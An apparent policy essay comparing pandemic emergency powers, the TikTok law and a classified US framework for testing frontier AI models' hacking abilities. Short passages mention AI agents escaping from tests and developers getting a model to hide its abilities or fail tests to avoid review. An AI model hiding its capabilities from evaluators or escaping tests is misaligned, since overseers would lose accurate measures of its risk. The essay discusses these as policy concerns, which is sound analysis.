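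The Swiss parliament passed the COVID-19 Act in September 2020 and brought it into force immediately, with nearly all its provisions due to expire at the end of 2021. Citizens can force a referendum on a law by collecting 50,000 signatures, and opponents of the Act did so, arguing that the authorities had prepared it in a rush and bypassed the people. They also forced referendums on two later amendments. The table compares these referendums with the first two renewal votes in the Commons, using results from Fowler and the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *Popular votes*.

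| Date | Who voted | What they were deciding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2020 | House of Commons | Whether to keep the Coronavirus Act's temporary provisions | 330 to 24 in favour |
| 25 March 2021 | House of Commons | The same question | 484 to 76 in favour |
| 13 June 2021 | Swiss voters | The COVID-19 Act of September 2020 | 60.2 per cent in favour; turnout 59.6 per cent |
| 28 November 2021 | Swiss voters | Amendments of March 2021, including the COVID certificate | 62.0 per cent in favour; turnout 65.7 per cent |
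| 18 June 2023 | Swiss voters | Extension of some provisions to mid-2024 | 61.9 per cent in favour; turnout 42.5 per cent |

These results are an imprecise measure of support for restrictions. The 2020 Act mainly provided financial aid, which the government expected to cost about 30 billion francs, so many people had money at stake in the first vote. The second vote also combined aid with controls, according to the Swiss government's *Amendment of 19 March 2021 to the COVID-19 Act* (2021). The amendment expanded support for people who had received little and created the legal basis for a certificate showing that the holder had been vaccinated, had recovered from COVID or had been tested. For a time, people needed the certificate to enter a restaurant.

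The aid had ended by the third vote, but the share in favour had hardly changed. This suggests that the aid was not the only reason for the earlier results. The comparison is rough, though, because no restrictions were in force by then and far fewer people voted.

The public also voted late, with the first referendum coming almost nine months after Parliament passed the Act. According to the Swiss government's *COVID-19 Act* (2023), if voters had rejected the final extension in June, the provisions would have lapsed only in mid-December, leaving the authorities six months to prepare.

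Swissinfo's *Why the Swiss have voted three times on the Covid-19 law* quotes the political scientist Giada Gianola, who thinks the "yes" votes strengthened the legitimacy of the government's decisions. She also acknowledges the risk that a "no" would have made the pandemic very hard to manage. But before the November 2021 vote, some demonstrators attacked journalists, and many people thought the police had responded too harshly.

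By Scharpf's definition, legitimacy depends on whether the losing side accepts the result. After losing two referendums on Switzerland's COVID-19 Act, opponents collected 60,000 signatures for a third, so at least some of them still thought the procedure worth using. People in Britain who disliked the lockdowns had no comparable procedure. But nobody can say how much the referendums changed Swiss resentment of the rules or compliance with them, because we can't observe how the Swiss would have reacted without them.

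### Why trust rose and then fell

Public support for governments in Western Europe rose slightly at the start of the COVID-19 lockdowns. The political scientist Damien Bol and colleagues used a survey that happened to be running there in March and April 2020 to compare people who answered just before their country locked down with people who answered just after. By small margins, the later group trusted government more, was more satisfied with democracy, and was more likely to support the party of the prime minister or president.

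This design is better than a simple comparison of countries because chance largely determined whether someone answered a few days before or after a lockdown. However, infections were also rising during those days. The political scientist Dominik Schraff examined Dutch data from March 2020 and attributed the rise in trust mainly to fear of the growing epidemic, not to the lockdown.

Sweden, which had no lockdown like those elsewhere in Europe, offers some support for his view. *Social and political trust diverge during a crisis* cites research by Esaiasson and colleagues showing that trust in institutions rose there too, even among people politically distant from the governing parties. But the article also cites studies in which exposure to COVID, or reminders of it, reduced political trust. Gianola mentions Swiss research from 2021 that found fear of the virus raised trust while anger lowered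 it.

The clearest evidence of a government losing trust through its own conduct comes from England. On 22 May 2020, newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, Prime Minister Boris Johnson's chief adviser, had driven his family about 260 miles from London to Durham during the lockdown. Johnson kept him in his job. Daisy Fancourt and colleagues at University College London were already surveying more than 40,000 people repeatedly. In a letter to *The Lancet* that year, they reported that confidence in the government's handling of the pandemic fell sharply in England in the days after the story broke. Confidence did not fall comparably among people in Scotland and Wales, who were asked about their own governments.

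The fall is hard to blame on weariness with the pandemic, which would have affected all three nations. The respondents were volunteers rather than a random sample, so the fall may have been larger or smaller in the whole population, but its timing is hard to explain without Cummings. The study is much weaker evidence about behaviour. The government began easing the lockdown around the same time, so people may have followed the rules less closely for other reasons.

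In a 2022 study in *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators compared infection rates in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. After adjusting for differences such as the age of the population, they found that countries with more trust in government, and especially more trust between people, tended to have fewer infections. Official ratings of pandemic preparedness had no meaningful association with infection rates.

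The researchers estimated that global infections would have been about 13 per cent lower if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40 per cent lower if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust between people. But they made clear that these estimates hold only if trust caused the difference in infections. Countries with high trust also tend to have less corruption and more capable officials, and the study could not fully separate the effects of these advantages from those of trust.

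Data on individuals are less consistent. A survey in *How Political and Social Trust Can Impact Social Distancing Practices During COVID-19* found no overall association between political trust and how much people said they kept their distance from others. Among people with little political trust, those who trusted other people more reported keeping their distance less, which is the opposite of what the international study might lead a reader to expect. *Trust, Governance, and the Covid‐19 Pandemic* notes that early surveys usually linked trust with obeying the rules, but sometimes linked mistrust with it. A person who thinks the government is incompetent may stay at home because she does not expect it to protect her.

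Australian research bears more directly on what officials can do to earn trust. *COVID-19 Conspiracies, Trust in Authorities, and Duty to Comply with Social Distancing* found that people trusted the government more if they thought it was handling the pandemic effectively. This association was nearly three times as strong as the one between trust and fair treatment by the police, though both remained after the researchers controlled for age, politics and belief in conspiracies. In the terms used for AI policy, output legitimacy seems to have mattered more than throughput legitimacy. But people who already trusted the government probably also rated it as more effective, so the survey cannot establish which came first.

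Americans' confidence in scientists fell after the early months of the pandemic. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists dropped from 87 per cent in April 2020 to 73 per cent in October 2023, and had recovered only to 76 per cent a year later. Most of the fall was among Republicans, 38 per cent of whom had little or no confidence in scientists by October 2023, up from 14 per cent in April 2020. Emergency measures may have contributed, but the surveys have no comparison group, and arguments about vaccines, schools and two presidential elections took place over the same years. The surveys also measured confidence in scientists, whereas mostly politicians imposed the rules.

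### The cost of a week's delay

In November 2025, the UK COVID-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its report on political decisions that the government had done "too little, too late". It found that a mandatory lockdown on 16 March 2020, a week before the actual one, would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. The BMA's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* gives this as a 48 per cent reduction in first-wave deaths.

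The figure of 23,000 lives came from a model, because the earlier lockdown never happened. In *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Johnston (2026) traces it to Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial had published a very similar estimate in 2021. They fitted a model of how the virus spread to English data on cases, hospital admissions and deaths, then moved the lockdown forward a week and ran the model again. In the model, first-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400. An earlier lockdown could therefore have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives.

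Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two long-standing critics of lockdowns, accused the Inquiry in February 2026 of presenting speculative modelling as settled historical fact. They are right that the single figure sounds more certain than it is. The calculation depends on how far people would have changed their behaviour without an order. It also stops on 1 July 2020, so it does not cover whether some of the people saved by an earlier lockdown would have caught the virus in a later wave, before vaccines were available. These are good reasons to quote a range, but not to conclude that the delay was harmless, because infections were growing exponentially and even the low estimate is very large.

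The Inquiry's view was more complicated than the case for harsher measures that the finding is often used to support. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that Britain might have avoided a lockdown if it had introduced voluntary steps, such as social distancing and isolating people with symptoms, before 16 March. According to nen.press' *COVID verdict*, the Inquiry held that the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 saved lives but became inevitable only because of what governments had done and failed to do.

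Parliament did not cause the delay either. Ministers had the power to impose a lockdown under the 1984 law throughout, and they used it within three days of announcing their decision. They lost time in deciding. Britain therefore acted late even with little scrutiny, so the 23,000 deaths are not a good argument for bypassing legislators.

### The backlash against American governors

In the United States, governors made most of the emergency rules, and opponents challenged many of these rules in court. Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, declared an emergency in March 2020 and issued nearly 200 executive orders over the following months, according to the Mackinac Center's *Trump, Whitmer and the problem of emergency powers* (2026). The orders covered offices, schools, shops, medical procedures and travel. Whitmer maintained that she could extend the emergency without the legislature's consent.

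On 2 October 2020 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against Governor Gretchen Whitmer's continued use of emergency powers during the pandemic. All seven justices agreed that a 1976 law gave her no such powers after 30 April, because the legislature had not approved an extension. The court also voted four to three to strike down a 1945 law because it gave the governor too much of the legislature's power for an indefinite time.

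The ruling changed much less than the plaintiffs had hoped. Within days, the state's health department used a different statute to require masks and limit gatherings. A month later, it closed high schools and colleges to in-person teaching. The Mackinac Center, whose legal foundation helped bring the case, counts thirty Michigan laws that grant emergency powers. Opponents of the 1945 law collected enough signatures for the legislature to repeal it in 2021 without the governor's approval. But Whitmer vetoed eight bills in 2022 that would have limited other emergency laws.

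In May 2021, Pennsylvania's voters approved constitutional amendments that capped emergency declarations at 21 days and let the legislature end one by a simple majority, without the governor's signature. Previously, a declaration could last 90 days, and the governor could renew it. Legislators had tried to end the COVID emergency in 2020, but the state's supreme court held that the governor could veto their resolution, so they needed two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

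Party conflict explains part of this backlash. Whitmer and Pennsylvania's governor, Tom Wolf, were Democrats facing Republican legislatures. In 2021, Kentucky's Republican legislators overrode a Democratic governor's veto to limit his emergency orders. Ohio's Republican legislators, however, overrode a Republican governor's veto to impose similar limits. They seem to have objected to any governor ruling alone for a long time.

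Justice Neil Gorsuch of the US Supreme Court joined the argument in 2023. In a statement quoted in The New Republic's *What Neil Gorsuch Got Wrong About the Pandemic*, he accepted that executives must sometimes act decisively, but he warned against "rule by indefinite emergency edict" and complained that legislatures had too often been silent. The article called his fears for American democracy "deeply misplaced" and said his view of the courts' role in public health might be more dangerous than the restrictions. Michigan's experience suggests that both sides may overestimate judges' power to restrain executives, since the governor's administration turned to another statute after a court stopped her from using the first.

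### What AI policy can borrow

Frazier and Roger Bate both apply the pandemic's lessons to AI. Frazier wants limits on AI emergency powers. In *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, Bate argues that institutions rewarded overconfidence during the pandemic and punished anyone who admitted an error. He doubts that such institutions can be trusted to oversee AI. He also claims that officials rarely give up extraordinary powers willingly.

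The British and Swiss cases only partly support him, because officials gave up the emergency measures more readily than the powers behind them. Both countries ended their restrictions, and the Swiss provisions expired in 2024. But the 1984 law that made England's lockdowns possible remained available, and ministers moved some parts of the Coronavirus Act into ordinary legislation.

A sunset clause in a new AI shutdown statute would not stop the commerce secretary from imposing the same restriction under the export law when the first order expired. Congress could avoid Britain's mistake by limiting the restriction instead of the statute. For example, it could bar agencies from keeping a model offline for more than sixty days under any law unless Congress approves. Switzerland's rule would also suit AI, since it lets the government act at once but requires a bill within six months to continue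 the measure.

The Cummings affair is a warning to governments that exempt themselves from their own rules. If a president stopped private companies from training frontier models while the Pentagon went on training its own, the companies and the public would have reason to doubt that the danger was as serious as she claimed. One scandal in one country cannot show how much trust she would lose. But unless the government needs the exemption, she could easily avoid the problem by applying the ban to the Pentagon too.

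Officials should also say how unsure they are. The best evidence for this is an experiment that Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues published in 2021. They randomly gave Danish and American adults different descriptions of a hypothetical COVID vaccine. Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and did not make people more willing to take the vaccine. If a commerce secretary admitted that he did not know whether a jailbreak gave attackers anything new, he would therefore probably have more trouble defending his order that week, but the public would probably be more likely to believe his next warning.

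Other lessons apply less well to AI. Lockdowns needed the cooperation of tens of millions of people whom the police could not watch, while an order to stop training frontier models needs only that of a handful of companies, which are easier to inspect. Public trust may therefore matter less for immediate compliance with AI rules and more for whether those rules survive the next election. An order that takes a product away from the public, like the one against Fable 5, falls somewhere between a lockdown and a halt to training.

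Governments may also get less initial goodwill when they act urgently on AI. If Schraff is right, people rallied to their leaders in 2020 because they feared a disease that was filling hospitals. A government that acts before AI has caused visible harm cannot count on the same reaction and may face public anger from the start.

The greatest difference is in measurement. During the pandemic, officials could count infections, hospital admissions and deaths every week. If cases fell after a lockdown, they had some evidence that it was working, and if cases kept rising, they knew to try something else. There is no similar count of AI catastrophes that a rule prevented. If nothing went wrong during a sixty-day halt, supporters would say the halt had worked, opponents would say it had been unnecessary, and the facts would fit both claims. People still disagree this way about the Y2K bug. The Cato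 Institute lists it among past technology scares, but many programmers who repaired software before 2000 believe their work prevented a disaster.

Even for COVID, the number of lives saved had to be modelled, and the Inquiry's critics attacked the estimate for that reason. Modellers at least had months of data on how the virus spread. For AI, officials could count near misses, such as agents escaping from tests, and measure how often a model's safeguards fail. These figures would show whether a particular weakness was getting better or worse, but not how many disasters a rule had averted. If officials stated when issuing an order which figures would lead them to lift it, legislators could check those figures before voting on a renewal.

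## Secret evidence: the TikTok law and classified AI tests

Evidence about threats to national security is often secret, so citizens must decide whether to accept a measure without seeing the grounds for it. During the pandemic, by contrast, anyone could look up how many people were in hospital. Officials may have good reasons for secrecy. Publishing an intercepted message can show a foreign government which of its communication channels is insecure, and publishing a detailed account of how an AI model broke into a network can help other attackers. But secrecy can also hide a weak case, and outsiders cannot easily tell when it does, as they found when Commerce shut down Fable 5 without explanation.

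Congress faced the problem of secret evidence in 2024, when it passed a law against the video app TikTok after classified briefings. In June 2026, President Trump made secrecy a formal part of AI policy by ordering a classified test for frontier models.

### Debating the rules for keeping secrets

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in his 1999 article *Democratic Secrecy* that secrecy can serve democracy as well as threaten it. Voters may want a policy that works only if its details stay hidden, such as a police operation against a criminal gang. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (Mokrosinska, 2018) quotes his principle of "second order publicity about first order secrecy". Under this principle, citizens know that a secret exists and can debate the rules for keeping it, without learning the secret itself.

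Thompson and Amy Gutmann had already turned this idea into a test, which *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (Sagar, 2007) quotes and then criticises. Under this test, officials may hide the details of a policy but not the policy itself, and they must admit that they are hiding details. Citizens must be able to judge the policy in advance and review the details afterwards. A government that wanted secret prisons would therefore need public approval for having them, but could keep their locations secret.

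Immanuel Kant proposed a similar test in 1795, under which an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not be made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that this test allows some secrets. Police can keep the date of a raid secret, for example, if they can publicly defend the rule that lets them raid without warning. A government can even refuse to confirm that a document exists, provided the public has debated the grounds for such refusals and somebody checks how officials apply them.

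Rahul Sagar, also a political theorist, doubts that anyone can do the checking. He argues that only the executive can calculate the harm from disclosing a secret, because sharing the calculation would reveal the secret. Citizens therefore rely on the honesty of the officials they are trying to check. He expects citizens who demand reasons for the secrecy to get very general ones. His example was the total US intelligence budget, which officials had refused to publish for most of the previous half century. The example is weaker now because Congress passed a law in 2007 requiring publication, and the government has released the figure every year since.

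Sagar also finds it inadequate to share the secrets with legislators or judges, because the executive controls what they see and American courts have nearly always accepted its predictions of harm. Unlike an ordinary committee member, a member of a secret committee who suspects wrongdoing cannot decide alone to tell the public. A committee majority from the president's party may help conceal the wrongdoing, while an opposition majority may release secrets for political advantage.

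Sagar (2013), in a post about his book *Secrets and Leaks*, extends the argument to independent experts. They may not know enough about diplomacy to tell a cover-up from a delicate negotiation, and their own values will affect how they weigh disclosure against security. Political groups would also try to capture a body with such power, and the public could not tell whether they had succeeded. He cites the secret US court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance. Its legitimacy came under attack after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 showed what it had allowed.

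Sagar shows that no overseer can give citizens certainty, but Thompson's proposal can still reduce how much they must take on trust. If officials have published a rule, a journalist or a judge can compare it with information that later becomes public.

Mokrosinska argues in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that necessity, which officials usually cite to defend secrecy, cannot by itself give a government authority to keep secrets, because each new threat becomes a reason to lower the standard for secrecy again. At most, a community may later find no reason to regret what its leaders did. She distinguishes this vindication from justification, which requires reasons that officials could have given beforehand. Vindication still requires the community to learn eventually what its leaders did.

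### Eight days in the House

Members of the House introduced the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act on 5 March 2024. It gave TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, a deadline to sell the app's American business. If ByteDance missed the deadline, app stores and hosting companies would face heavy fines for distributing or supporting TikTok in the United States.

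The Energy and Commerce Committee held a classified hearing on 7 March and approved the bill the same day by 50 votes to none. Officials briefed the whole House in secret on 12 March, and the House passed the bill the next day by 352 votes to 65. House leaders later attached a revised version to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, and the Senate never voted on the bill alone. The Senate passed the package by 79 votes to 18 on 23 April, and President Biden signed it the next day.

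The public knew the two main allegations, which were that China could force ByteDance to hand over data on about 170 million American users and that it could secretly influence which videos they saw. There was some public evidence for the first, since ByteDance had admitted in December 2022 that employees had obtained journalists' data while trying to trace leaks. The government later conceded in court that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had manipulated TikTok's content in the United States, and the argument for the law was mostly about what China could do in future.

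Members who attended the briefings disagreed about what they had heard. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said that nothing in the House briefing was unique to TikTok. After a briefing for senators, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Marsha Blackburn said the information troubled them deeply and asked the intelligence agencies to declassify it so that TikTok's users could understand the danger. Voters could not tell whose account was more accurate. This is the weakness Sagar describes, though here the members could at least state their conclusions in public.

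### Why public support was weak

The Pew Research Center asked American adults four times whether they would support a government ban on TikTok. The figures are percentages, and each party's column includes independents who lean toward it.

| Survey | Support | Oppose | Not sure | Republicans in support | Democrats in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50 | 22 | 28 | 60 | 43 |
| September–October 2023 | 38 | 27 | 35 | 50 | 29 |
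| July–August 2024 | 32 | 28 | 39 | 42 | 24 |
| February–March 2025 | 34 | 32 | 33 | 39 | 30 |

Pew asked about a ban, but the law let ByteDance sell TikTok instead, so the poll results probably understate support for the law. Even so, support was much higher in the House, where 84 per cent of the members who voted yes or no backed the bill.

Secrecy is a poor explanation for the fall in public support for a ban, because most of the fall came between March and autumn 2023, months before Congress held the briefings. The evidence was just as secret in March, when half the public supported a ban, so secrecy cannot explain why support then fell, though it may help explain why officials could not win it back. The share of people who were unsure rose to 39 per cent in the summer after the law passed, which could equally mean that they had heard a warning they could not assess or that they had lost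 interest.

Partisanship explains some of the later changes in support. Trump had tried to ban TikTok in 2020 but came out against a ban in March 2024, and Republican support fell another eight points by that summer. Democratic support rose after he returned to office and began protecting the app. But Republican support had already fallen ten points before he changed his mind, and Democratic support did not rise when Biden signed the law.

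The app's popularity fits the data better. In early 2025, 12 per cent of TikTok users supported a ban, compared with 45 per cent of non-users. That 33-point gap is more than three times the gap between the parties, although users and non-users had access to the same public evidence. Some of the gap must reflect who installs the app, because people who distrust TikTok tend to avoid it. Most adults did not use TikTok, so its popularity cannot be the whole explanation.

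The best evidence that secrecy mattered comes from a Pew survey that asked opponents of a ban for their reasons. About three-quarters gave free speech as a major reason, and a smaller but still large share cited a lack of evidence that TikTok threatened national security. But people do not always know their own motives, and a user who wants to keep an app may find the evidence against it thin. Secrecy probably made the law harder to defend, but even with full disclosure, the government would have been asking people to give up something they enjoyed because of a harm that might never occur.

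### The court and the year without enforcement

When TikTok challenged the law, the Justice Department gave the appeals court classified evidence that the company's lawyers could not see. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025 without dissent and said it had relied only on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion, writing that secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns".

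The government therefore won without its classified evidence, which suggests that it could have argued more of its case in public from the start. But the classified briefings may still have influenced the result. The justices gave substantial weight to Congress's prediction of what China might do, and many members of Congress had made that prediction after hearing evidence the justices set aside.

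The law took effect on 19 January 2025. TikTok went offline for about half a day and returned after Trump, who was about to take office, promised not to enforce the law. On 20 January he ordered the Justice Department not to act for 75 days, partly so that his administration could review "sensitive intelligence" about the app. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified that a sale was well under way. Trump instead kept extending the pause until ByteDance completed a deal on 22 January 2026. The deal gave control of the US business to mostly American and allied investors and left ByteDance with a stake of just under a fifth. Trump had already declared that it met the law's requirements. Critics doubted this because the new company would license ByteDance's recommendation algorithm, and the law forbids the two companies from cooperating on such an algorithm.

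A statute that passed with large majorities and won a favourable Supreme Court ruling thus went unenforced for a year, with little public protest. Trump faced few consequences for ignoring it, probably in part because public support for the law was weak. Another reason was that hardly anyone could show the personal injury needed to sue over the pause.

### The classified test for AI models

In April 2026, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company said had found thousands of software vulnerabilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave agencies 60 days to create a way to identify models with such abilities (White House, 2026).

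The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA share responsibility for classified benchmarks that measure how well a model can hack, and they also set a threshold. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. An earlier draft set the period at up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE. Every step is voluntary for the developer.

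The order gives no reasons for classifying the tests, but several are plausible. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass or, if it wanted to avoid review, to fail. The tests may contain working attacks, or reveal which software flaws the NSA knows about but has not disclosed. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that early access could help the government with its own offensive hacking, which it would want to keep secret. The column also suggests that there is probably not much to hide yet, because nobody can reliably certify a model as safe, and notes that governments do not use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars.

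By 3 August the White House had announced that the framework was finished, but it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that they largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the document published. A large company that has read the framework can plan a release around it, which gives it an advantage over smaller competitors that have to guess what it contains.

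CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or even say whether a review had taken place. The public knew that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said so. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* had criticized the order in June for requiring no unclassified report to Congress and giving the government's auditors no role. The watchdog group Protect Democracy requested the framework under freedom-of-information law and sued for it. The government sent 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

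The order meets half of Gutmann and Thompson's test. Trump announced the policy and openly called the benchmarking classified, so citizens can argue about whether such a process should exist. But they cannot review how officials have used it, because they do not know which models the NSA has designated or what happened after those designations. They also had little chance to judge the process beforehand, since Congress did not vote on the order. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wants Congress to set the testing standards and make clear who is accountable for them.

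### Secret methods and public criteria

Officials could publish the standard and still keep the tests classified. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export controls have worked this way for decades. The encryption rules gave key lengths in bits, so a company could tell whether it needed a licence, while the government's assessment methods stayed secret. The Atlantic Council essay also accepts that some technical details must remain classified, but argues that companies need to see the standard to plan around it.

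For AI, the government might announce publicly that it will review any model able to take over a corporate network of a given complexity without human help, but keep the test network secret. A developer could run its own trials and have a fair idea before training finished of whether its model would be reviewed.

Measuring a model's abilities is harder than counting bits, because two laboratories can test the same model and get different results, depending on how much time and which tools they give it. Computing power is easy to measure, and De Mooy considers it useful for deciding which models to examine but a poor definition of danger, because later training can add abilities with little extra computing. Developers might also aim just below a published threshold. The public would benefit if they did so by making models worse at hacking, but they might instead get a model to hide its ability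 during tests. Secret tests help guard against that, which is a good reason to keep the methods classified after publishing the criteria.

De Mooy also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Developers would get written reasons for each decision and could appeal, and a model could go ahead if the review period ran out, unless officials invoked a specific legal power. None of this would help an attacker much. Officials could start by publishing the list of organisations that get early access. By her count there are about 100, and officials have published no criteria for choosing them.

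Britain had already shown that a government can publish results without revealing its tests. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. The model solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking problems. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute warned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

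A reader could learn from this roughly how dangerous the model was and why the estimate might be too high, but could not use it to attack anyone. The institute had an easier job than the NSA because it had no power to restrict the model, so its findings did not expose a company to an order. It also depends on developers for early access, which may make it reluctant to embarrass them. CAISI, its American counterpart, reportedly lost permission to publish such results days after Trump signed the order.

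### How a summary can mislead

Publishing a summary of secret evidence is a compromise that can leave the public worse informed than publishing nothing. In October 2002, as Congress debated whether to authorise war with Iraq, US intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Three days later they released a public version.

The public version presented opinions as facts by removing many phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess". In the classified text, the agencies admitted that they had little specific information about Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile. The public text left this out but still estimated the stockpile's size. It also omitted the State Department's view that the evidence did not show Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the aluminium tubes that supposedly proved the nuclear case,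 but not that they included the Energy Department's experts, who knew the most about such equipment.

The House voted for war on 10 October, six days after the public version appeared, and the Senate followed within hours. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. The classified estimate was also badly wrong, because Iraq had no stockpiles, so publishing it in full would not have corrected the main error. But it would have shown readers how uncertain the agencies were and where they disagreed.

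Members of Congress could have read the full text, but The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read past the five-page summary. Bob Graham, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, read the full text and voted against the war, but he could not tell voters about the classified passages that worried him.

An official summary of an AI test could mislead in the same way. "The model can carry out cyberattacks" may mean that it succeeded once in a hundred attempts against an undefended network. The British institute's report was useful largely because it gave the number of attempts and disclosed the lack of defenders along with the headline result.

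### What each remedy lets the public know

The table compares five ways of checking secret evidence by what citizens would learn from each.

| Remedy | What citizens learn | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declassified summary | The claim and some of the evidence | Before or soon after the decision | The agency making the claim chooses what to include |
| Cleared legislators | Whether members they trust are persuaded | Before a vote, if there is one | Members cannot explain why, and may follow their party |
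| Security-cleared advocates | That somebody challenged the evidence, and who won | During a court case | The advocate usually cannot discuss the secrets with the client |
| Independent reviewers | A published judgment on whether the evidence supports the claim | Months or years later | They need access, and the government may choose or dismiss them |
| Later release | The evidence itself | Often decades later | The executive usually decides when release is safe |

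Cleared legislators can check secret evidence fastest, but they tell the public the least. Sagar (2009), in *Who Holds the Balance*, adds that partisanship undermines oversight even when lawmakers get the information. Partisanship was less of a problem in the TikTok briefings than in most, because members of both parties were willing to disagree with their own side.

Security-cleared advocates, like those in the British tribunal Dyzenhaus discusses, do more to protect the target of a measure than to inform the public. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that a detained person must still learn enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. A similar rule would have helped Anthropic in June, when it needed officials to tell it which danger they had in mind.

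Independent reviewers are the most help to citizens who want to know whether a claim based on secret evidence is true. After Snowden revealed the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, officials defended the programme by citing dozens of disrupted terrorist plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members could see the classified files, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year.

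This example partly answers Sagar, because the reviewers contradicted the executive and published their reasoning. But it also supports him, because they examined the programme only after a leak. He argues that democracies depend on leaks to uncover abuses, even though leakers are unelected and may have bad judgment or motives. In *Secrets and Leaks*, a review of Sagar's book in a CIA journal, Manosevitz agrees that leaks prompt Congress and the courts to act, but stresses the damage they do. The board has also proved easy to weaken, since Trump left it without a quorum in January 2025 by removing its three Democratic members.

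Later release would work better for AI tests than for most intelligence. Sagar objects that nobody can say in advance when a secret will become harmless, so an executive can postpone release indefinitely. In 2001 George W. Bush let sitting presidents block the release of their predecessors' papers, shortly before some of Ronald Reagan's were due out. A software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once users have installed the repair. Security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The government could set a similar deadline for releasing the evidence behind an AI restriction and extend it only if a reviewer outside the NSA agreed that the danger remained.

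Until then, officials would have to rely on a summary. The Iraq estimate suggests they could make it more trustworthy by stating how confident they are, describing the test conditions and naming any agency that disagrees. A cleared reviewer who had read the full evidence could then publish a short statement on whether the summary was fair. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith". Citizens would still have to place some trust in the reviewer, but they would no longer depend only on the agency that wanted the restriction.

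## Poll majorities and the 2026 US midterm elections

Officials who cannot show the public their evidence about a danger may still claim that voters want them to act. In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Lau and colleagues wrote a month later that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. Officials claim a mandate when they say they have authority to pursue a policy because voters chose it. If voters had chosen AI rules, Congress could legislate quickly without losing much input legitimacy, since the public would already have had its say.

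The polls seemed to conflict on whether AI had influenced people's votes. In an exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A week after the election, Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote".

### One exit poll under several names

News reports usually credit the 56 per cent to NBC. The NBC, CBS and Associated Press (AP) results all come from the Voter Poll, which the polling company SSRS ran for the AP and six television networks (SSRS, 2026). *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) treats them as separate surveys, and splits the 56 per cent into 23 per cent who said "crucial" and 33 per cent who said "major". According to the methods statement for the previous year's edition (SSRS, 2025), the partners write the questionnaire together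 and each network may put its own name on the poll. The AP's figure of about one in four voters who called AI data centres crucial is almost certainly a rounding of the 23 per cent that NBC reports.

The AP's edition of the poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) gives a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points for the full sample, so chance cannot explain the gap between 56 per cent and 1 per cent.

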